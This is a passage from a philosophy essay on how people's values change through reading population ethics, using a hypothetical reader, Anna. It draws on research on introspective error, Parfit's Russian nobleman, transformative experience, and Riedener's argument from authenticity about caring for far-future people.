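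Even if Anna remembers her old view correctly, she could be wrong in saying that Parfit's argument changed it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier wandered past and set one cord swinging. They usually tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had thought of this, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew from other trials didn't help. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord hadn't.

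Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their responses by asking what would plausibly cause them, not by observing the cause. Such explanations are often correct, since plausible causes are often real ones. But to someone who respects philosophy, an argument is a very plausible cause of a moral change and a friend's approval is an embarrassing one, so Anna will tend to credit Parfit whichever of the two changed her mind. Much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence concerns influences that experimenters had disguised, whereas Anna knows that she read a book. If she is mistaken, it is more likely to be about how much the book mattered.

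Looking for reasons can change the attitude a person is trying to explain. In an experiment by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), students chose a poster to take home. Those who first had to think about their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster from the others, and three weeks later they were less happy with it. The researchers think that people who look for reasons pick ones that are easy to put into words, and may adopt the attitude those reasons support until their original feelings return. They expect this mainly when people know little about the subject or when their feelings and beliefs about it conflict. Both are likely to be true of someone new to population ethics. If someone describes their values on the evening they finish an essay on why extinction matters, the description may be accurate but still not predict what they will care about a month later.

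### Calling a change a return to the true self

People also use the language of discovery to express approval. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe described people whose behaviour had changed, for instance from morally bad to good or the reverse. Readers were more likely to say that someone's true self had emerged when the change was for the better. A second study used changes that American liberals and conservatives evaluate differently, and each side tended to see the true self in the changes it approved of.

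In a third study, some participants read about a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. Others read about a man who believes that homosexuality is acceptable but has negative feelings about it. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to identify the first man's true self with his feelings, and the second man's with his belief. So participants chose whichever they thought was good, rather than following a general rule that feelings, or considered beliefs, are what a person really values.

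In 2018, Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported the same tendency in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as well as the United States, even among people with a low opinion of humanity. But participants in these studies judged strangers from short descriptions, and they might have better evidence when judging a close friend.

If Anna's friends say that she has finally become who she really was, they are probably telling her that they like her new views. A friend who runs a malaria charity might say instead that a clever book had led her away from herself. They could disagree in this way even if they all knew the same things about her. Newman and colleagues asked about other people, but Anna may well judge herself in the same way. Coming to care about future lives for good reasons includes approving of that care, so she would be inclined to describe the change as a discovery even if she had been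 firmly neutral before. If she had become more selfish, she would more likely say that something had happened to her.

### What a report is still good for

Most of these errors affect what people say about the past or about causes. Anna's account of what she cares about now is safer to trust, particularly if it commits her to a specific choice. "I would choose 80 happy future lives over ten living children" leaves much less room for a flattering reinterpretation than "I care deeply about the future". Somebody can also compare it with her answer next year, using the tests that distinguish between the explanations of her change.

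Things Anna wrote at the time are better evidence of her earlier values than her memory is. Goethals and Reckman could detect the students' mistakes only because they had the first questionnaire. An old email in which Anna says that her friends' decision to stop at one child was no loss to anyone is direct evidence of a neutral judgement. One saying that she hopes humanity has a bright future is much less useful, because she could have meant that whoever lives later should live well, and today she will be tempted to read the total view into it.

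Records of people's choices can correct their memory of the order of events. If Anna's bank statements show that she began giving to prevent extinction in March, and she first opened Parfit's book in June, the book didn't start the change. Records partly support MacAskill's account. In its first years, Giving What We Can asked its members to pledge money to fight poverty in developing countries, which he says was his priority at the time. But the pledge can't confirm that he felt little concern for the long-term future, or that arguments changed his mind.

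Anna should trust the bank statement more than her memory of why she made the payment. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, a review of research on memory after decisions, reports that people often credit the option they chose with good features that belonged to the one they rejected. Anna may remember that she gave to a malaria charity because it would protect future generations, when only the leaflet from the charity she rejected mentioned them.

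How far to trust Anna's account of her reasoning also depends on when she gives it. In 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thoughts more reliably while solving a problem than when asked to explain what they did later. Notes in the margin of her copy of Parfit might show that she objected to one premise, accepted it two pages later, and felt nothing until she reached the image of history as a single day. She probably wouldn't remember that sequence after telling the story a dozen times.

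A reader who is about to start on population ethics can do better than Anna by first writing down her own answers to the questions about ten living children and a couple's unborn second child, and how sure she is of each. If she has no answer, she should write that down too, because it will be very hard to remember later.

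## Whether the earlier self should welcome the change

A reader who writes down her answers before starting on population ethics might also want to protect them. If she is sure that ten living children matter more than any number of possible people, she has some reason to guard against a future self who disagrees. The strength of that reason depends on the kind of change she expects. If the reading will only show her what follows from her values, or help her picture what she already cares about, she should welcome it. If it will replace one of her final values, her later self will spend her money on something she doesn't now want.

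### The Russian nobleman

Parfit describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise that she never will. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them, asks her to revoke the document, and says that he releases her from her promise.

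Normally the person who receives a promise can cancel it. Someone who has made you promise never to give her cigarettes can't cancel the promise by begging for one, because addiction clouds her judgement, but the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. He can cancel the promise even though he told his wife in advance to ignore him, just as a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order can still call it off. Parfit concludes that the wife can consider herself bound only if she thinks that the man she made the promise to no longer exists. She loved and married a young idealist, and her cynical husband is at most his later self. On Parfit's view of identity, this can be accurate, because the memories, intentions and character traits that connect a person to his past can weaken over time.

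Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this reasoning undermines the document too. If people can bind only their present selves, as Parfit says, then the young man can't give away land that his later self will inherit. The wife has probably also changed a good deal in twenty years, so her younger self's promise may not bind her. And if her husband's loss of ideals is like a death, she is his widow, but the document requires his wife's consent. Beck's most serious objection is that a man who gives up socialism keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, so if identity is a matter of degree, he also keeps some of his right to release her.

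Readers' responses to the story also depend on what they think of socialism, or at least of generosity. When Parfit first told it in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the young man asked his wife to regard the older one "only as his later self". In the 1984 version, he says "corrupted later self". Suppose instead that a young nobleman believes peasants are unfit to own land. He is afraid he will become a socialist, so he signs a document leaving his estates to other nobles. In middle age, he does become a socialist. Few readers would want his wife to hold him to the document, although he too has lost ideals he considered essential. So readers probably sympathize with the first young man mostly because they approve of his plan.

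If the peasants ought to have the land, the wife has a reason to refuse her husband, whichever self she owes her loyalty to. If she doesn't know what is right, she can ask why he changed. He may have grown used to the company of rich landowners, or he may have discovered that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year. In the second case, revoking the document would serve the young man's aim of making the peasants better off, so his wife could honour both selves by agreeing.

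### A pledge to people alive today

Suppose that before Anna read any population ethics, she put $60,000 into a trust that pays a disease charity $3,000 a year for twenty years. She made her friend Marta promise never to let her redirect the money. Ten years later Anna has read Parfit, and she asks Marta to let the remaining $30,000 go towards preventing human extinction.

Marta can consent easily if Anna has only learned facts, such as how long the Earth will stay habitable, because the younger Anna would have asked for the same thing if she had known them. Marta can also consent easily if Anna drew her conclusion from principles she already held firmly, although Marta should check that Anna was surer of those principles than of her old indifference to possible people. If Anna is asking the day after watching a film about the end of the world, Marta should tell her to ask again in six months.

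If Anna has made a vague value definite, her younger self can't complain of betrayal, because the vague value left the question open. But she may have settled the question in her pledge, since someone who writes "for people alive today" into a legal document has decided whom she wants to help, at least with that money.

The conflict is hardest to avoid if the younger Anna firmly gave possible people no weight and the older one has acquired a new final value. Even then, Anna still cares about sick children, whereas the Russian stopped caring about the peasants, so it would be strange for Marta to treat the younger Anna as dead. But the children would still lose $30,000, and the younger Anna has good reason to object to that.

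The charity may object too. If it has hired nurses because Anna promised it the money, the charity can release her from that promise, but Marta can't. Beck points out that if selves could bind only themselves, nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise. People rely on such promises, and the nurses need to be paid whatever Anna now thinks of possible people. The fairest arrangement is probably for the trust to keep paying the charity and for Anna to give whatever else she can spare to the cause she now prefers.

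### Giving weight to values one does not yet hold

Anna could also have planned for the change by giving her expected future values some weight from the start. Parfit discusses Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If these are only preferences, it is prudent for him to keep his options open. But if he thinks his future values are worthless, Parfit says, it would be irrational to give them the same weight as the values he now believes in.

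The young man might instead expect to become wiser. Parfit answers that if the man can predict a particular change of mind and thinks it will be an improvement, he has in effect already changed his mind. This is right, but Anna may not be able to predict a particular change. Before she reads anything, she can believe both that possible people don't count and that she will be better able to judge after studying both sides.

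Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, compare two policies for people who want to do as much good as possible and expect their preferences to change. Such people can act only on their present preferences or give equal weight to the ones they expect to have later. Suppose Anna's w is now zero and she expects it to be 0.2 after she reads the book about utopia. On her present preferences, no number of possible lives outweighs ten children, but her later self would switch at 50 lives. If she averages the two weights, she gets 0.1 and switches at 100 lives.

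Acting only on present preferences seems arbitrary if the later Anna will be at least as well informed and rational. But giving her selves equal weight requires her to act partly on preferences she now finds alien, and to decide which selves to count. If she had read about the man with the potatoes instead, her w would have stayed at zero. Including that possible Anna lowers the average to about 0.067, so she switches at 150 lives. Sebo and Paul ask why she should stop at her own possible selves, when other people may be just as well informed. Parfit raises the same difficulty. If doubting her own judgement gives Anna a reason to defer to her future self, it also gives her a reason to defer to every sensible person who disagrees with her.

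### Experiences that people cannot assess beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some choices are hard to make rationally because they change the person who makes them. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) distinguishes two kinds of change. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or how she defines herself. Trying a new kind of food may teach someone a taste she could not have learned from a description, but it is unlikely to be personally transformative. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both, such as becoming a parent.

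Many people try to decide whether to have a child by imagining life as a parent and comparing it with life without children. Paul thinks people who have never had a child can't imagine being a parent well enough to do this. Sebo and Paul add that the problem is worse than ordinary uncertainty. Someone who has never been a parent may have good estimates of the probabilities in Yudkowsky's formula but no accurate value to multiply them by.

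Because her preferences will change, the would-be parent must also decide whether to judge by the ones she has now or the ones she will have later. Asking people who have already made the choice doesn't settle this. In Paul's main example, Dracula offers to turn you into a vampire, and all the vampires you consult are delighted with their lives. They may be right, or the bite may have changed what they want. Anna would face a similar difficulty if she asked people who work on preventing extinction whether they were glad to have read Parfit.

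Not everyone accepts that Paul has found a problem for decision theory. *Rational preference in transformative experiences* argues that she does not engage critically with traditional accounts of the theory. But even if the formal theory is sound, someone can have trouble deciding whether to use their earlier or later self's preferences.

### Whether reading an argument is a case of this kind

Paul suggests that reading a new kind of book may be a trivial case, since a reader who doesn't like it can move on. An argument seems safer still. Anna can ask whether "exactly as good as" is transitive without first coming to care about possible people. A friend can tell her the premises and the conclusion in a couple of minutes, and she can object to any step by standards she already has. An equally short description of being a vampire would help her much less. Anna can also judge the argument without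 knowing what her own life will be like, because the argument is about whether it is good for happy people to exist.

Still, she can assess the argument before she accepts it, but she has to hear it first, and hearing it might move her in ways that have little to do with its merits. She also doesn't know what it will be like to care about the far future. She may find it inspiring, or she may lie awake worrying about nuclear war. If her peace of mind matters to the decision, Paul's problem does arise.

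Years of reading fit Paul's account better than a single argument does. *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences happen gradually and cumulatively. Anna could easily put down any one book, but after five years she may have a new job, new friends and a different idea of what makes a life worthwhile, and she can't undo all that by giving up reading.

Anna could try a little of this life first, perhaps by spending a weekend with people who work on preventing extinction. Sebo and Paul discuss such trials for an altruist considering a career in finance to give away her earnings. A trial realistic enough to be informative may already change her preferences, and one that doesn't may tell her little about the real thing. They also ask whether an altruist who changed her mind after some years in finance would be responding to new arguments or rationalising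 what her colleagues had taught her to want. Anna can ask herself whether the same arguments would have persuaded her if they had come from a stranger she disliked.

### What makes a change of values legitimate

An earlier self who wants to prevent every change in her values is asking too much. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people can't consider every situation in advance. Sooner or later they meet one that they have no attitude towards, and to form one they must change their values. She distinguishes three kinds of change:

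- In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one, as when someone who ate meat becomes a vegetarian because she now thinks that animals matter morally.
- In development, a person adds a value and keeps those she had, as when someone who values courage comes to value compassion too.
- Refinement is close to specification. Someone who thought that honesty meant not saying false things might come to think that it also rules out other ways of deceiving people.

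An earlier self may have reason to fear development. If Anna develops a concern for possible people and her income stays the same, she will have less money for her old concern. Refinement is not always harmless either. Ammann gives the example of a child who hates violence and might grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a powerful state can keep violence down. Each adult could say that she had stayed true to the child's feelings, but each would be appalled by the other.

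Ammann thinks a change of this sort is genuine only if it could have gone differently. If the outcome was inevitable, the person may just have been unfolding a value she already held. But inevitability doesn't prove this. If a pill made everyone who took it accept the total view, the result would be inevitable, but nobody would conclude that they had all accepted it before.

A change like that would be illegitimate even if the total view is true, because it would bypass the person's judgement. To respect her judgement, whoever influences her should at least give her accurate information. If a friend turns Anna against her old charity by telling her falsely that bed nets don't work, she has a complaint as soon as she finds out. The information should also be balanced, so someone who gives her the book about the utopia should mention the equally accurate one about the potatoes.

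Manipulation is harder to define than lying. One rough test is whether the method would still work if Anna knew how it worked. The argument about Cain is at least as persuasive to someone who understands every step. But suppose a discussion group praises new members for mentioning future generations and falls silent when they mention malaria. If Anna noticed the pattern, she would probably trust her new enthusiasm less. The test isn't perfect. A photograph of a starving child moves even people who know exactly why a charity chose it, and it may be showing them something they ought to see.

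Anna should also be able to change her mind again, and she could lose that ability without anyone physically restraining her. If her salary, her flat and most of her friends depend on her believing that extinction is the most important problem, she could lose nearly everything by reconsidering. A lifelong promise made in her first month of enthusiasm would also make it harder to change course. The Russian's document had a similar effect, since he designed it to stop his later self from acting on second thoughts. He could say that those second thoughts would be corrupt, but people who want to keep others from reconsidering usually say something like that.

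The later self's approval is a poor test by itself because, as Carlsmith noted, brainwashing can produce it too. But requiring the earlier self to approve of the change beforehand gives bad values too much protection. A slave-owner would have wrongly refused to become someone who cared about slaves' freedom. It is better to require the earlier self to approve of the method, but not necessarily the result. Before Anna starts, she could agree to read Broome and Frick, discuss them with friends on both sides, wait a year, and then act on whatever she believes. If she still thinks afterward that this was a sensible way to decide, her earlier and later selves have both endorsed the method. She should write the agreement down, since she may misremember what she approved of.

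A change that meets all these conditions can still end in a mistake, and someone can be tricked into adopting a good value. The conditions help an earlier self decide whether to trust a change when she can't yet tell whether its result is right.

### Caring about people one cannot understand

Looking back, Parfit welcomed the widening of his own concern. But some philosophers think that caring about people who are too remote has drawbacks. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener argues that people have reason to care less about those who will live ten thousand or a hundred thousand years from now than about strangers alive today. If so, Anna's earlier self might have reason to resist part of the change even if nobody misled or pressured her.

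Riedener does not think time matters in itself. If the whole universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, you would have just as much reason today to buy your partner a birthday present. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that it is good to bring happy people into existence, so his objection doesn't rely on neutrality about creating them.

Riedener begins with Leah, who teaches Zen in Melbourne, although meditation bores her and she doesn't really understand the philosophy she lectures on. She feels at home only in her modern dance classes. Riedener says that her life is inauthentic because she organises it around something whose value she doesn't appreciate. To appreciate something's value, a person has to respond to what makes it valuable. Someone who has lost her sense of taste can praise a soup, but she can't appreciate how delicious it is.

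Riedener assumes that a good life contains several kinds of goods, such as friendship and achievement, and that life in the far future will be radically unlike ours. People might, for example, sense magnetic fields and enjoy performances in which magnets move around them. Anna couldn't appreciate such performances or even predict them. She can only want far-future people to have good lives, whatever those involve. Riedener thinks a life built around this desire would be a little like Leah's, though he doesn't dismiss the desire as a fetish, as Smith might.

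His other argument is about meaning. In his example, Egan donates sperm to a clinic, and Djamila uses it to have a daughter, Imani, whom she brings up alone with great care. Imani has a very good life. When Egan meets her fifty years later, he says that her life gives his as much meaning as it gives Djamila's. Riedener thinks Egan is wrong, because the particular things that make Imani's life good express Djamila's character and efforts much more than his. People who help the far future are in Egan's position or worse, since countless events they can't foresee will come between their actions and the lives that result.

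An impartialist, who thinks that everyone's interests count equally, will find this self-indulgent. Parfit writes that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space, and that a man who carelessly shoots an arrow into a distant wood can't excuse himself by saying he doesn't know whom he hit. A stranger's life isn't worth less because saving it would add little meaning to Anna's. Sebo and Paul observe that many people who try to do the most good care more about doing so than about avoiding alienation.

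The impartialist can also appeal to numbers. Riedener imagines a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting a septillion (10²⁴) people, or 10¹⁵ people on average. Even if each counts for only a hundred-thousandth as much as a person alive today, together they count for as much as ten billion living people, more than the Earth's present population.

Riedener replies that authenticity needn't be selfish. A talented politician in Eritrea might turn down a lucrative consulting job that would let her do slightly more good by funding better conditions on Chinese factory farms. Her reason could be loyalty to her fellow Eritreans, with no thought of herself. He also refuses to treat priority for contemporaries as a discount rate, since a large enough future would still outweigh the present whatever the rate. He thinks that at some point, in some contexts, people may put their contemporaries first however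 many future people are at stake. He doesn't say exactly where that point is, so he only partly answers the impartialist's objection about numbers.

Riedener's argument from authenticity is also stronger for future music than for future pain. He admits that people could care authentically about pleasure in the far future if pleasure were all that made lives good. But pain can be bad for people even if many things besides pleasure are good for them. Anna has been in pain, so she can understand why agony would be bad for someone a hundred thousand years from now, whatever that person's music is like. To justify caring less about this suffering, he would have to rely mainly on his argument about meaning, and a sufferer could fairly ask why the meaning of Anna's life should count for so much.

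In any case, he objects only to an extreme kind of change. He agrees that people should probably do much more for the far future than they do now, and he allows that humanity's flourishing as a species may be a goal that people can appreciate. He would not object to Anna moving half her giving. He worries about a version of her who decides everything by its effects on the far future, and who helps a sick child only when those effects are exactly equal. Anna's earlier self could welcome the change she made and still ask Marta to speak up if she ever started to live like that.
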